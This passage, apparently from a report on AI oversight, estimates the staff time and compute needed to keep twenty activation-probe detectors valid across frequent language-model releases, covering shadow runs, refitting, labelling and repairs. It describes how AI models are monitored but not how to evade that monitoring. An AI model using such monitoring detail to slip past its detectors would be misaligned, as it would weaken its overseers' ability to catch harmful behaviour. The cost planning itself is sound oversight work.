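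Before switching models, the team should run the old model with its old detectors and the new model with its new ones on the same conversations. Reviewers need to read only the cases where the two sets of detectors disagree. The new detectors can then score live traffic for a week without blocking anything, while the old model stays available in case they fail.

### The work for 20 detectors

The estimate below is for an organisation that has 20 detectors and adopts a new model every two months. It assumes eight-hour days, 3,000 labelled examples per detector and software that already automates the fitting.

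| Task at each release | Assumption | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt the capture code and rerun the examples | Once for all detectors | 3 |
| Refit the probes and check the test results | 2 hours per detector | 5 |
| Label new answers | 5 detectors, 500 answers each, 1 minute per answer | 5 |
| Review disagreements between old and new | 50 per detector, 5 minutes each | 10 |
| Repair detectors that fail the tests | 4 detectors, 3 days each | 12 |
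| Total | | 35 |

Keeping the detectors valid through six releases a year takes 210 person-days, about one full-time job. Computing costs little by comparison. At 48 cents per million tokens, running the 60,000 labelled examples at 500 tokens each costs $14, and running 100,000 ordinary conversations of 10,000 tokens each costs $480. These costs cover all 20 detectors, because they can share the same activations.

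The number of repairs is the least certain figure. If refitting always worked, the yearly total would fall to about 140 days, and if every detector needed three days of repairs, it would rise to about 500. Discarding the labelled examples would add 125 days to every release, because 60,000 new ones would have to be labelled at a minute each.

Time may be a tighter limit than money. Two months contain about 40 working days, so one person doing all this work would finish just before the next model arrived. The organisation must either assign several people briefly at each release or skip some releases. A company that monitors a closed model through a proxy can choose its own schedule, because the proxy changes only when the company replaces it.
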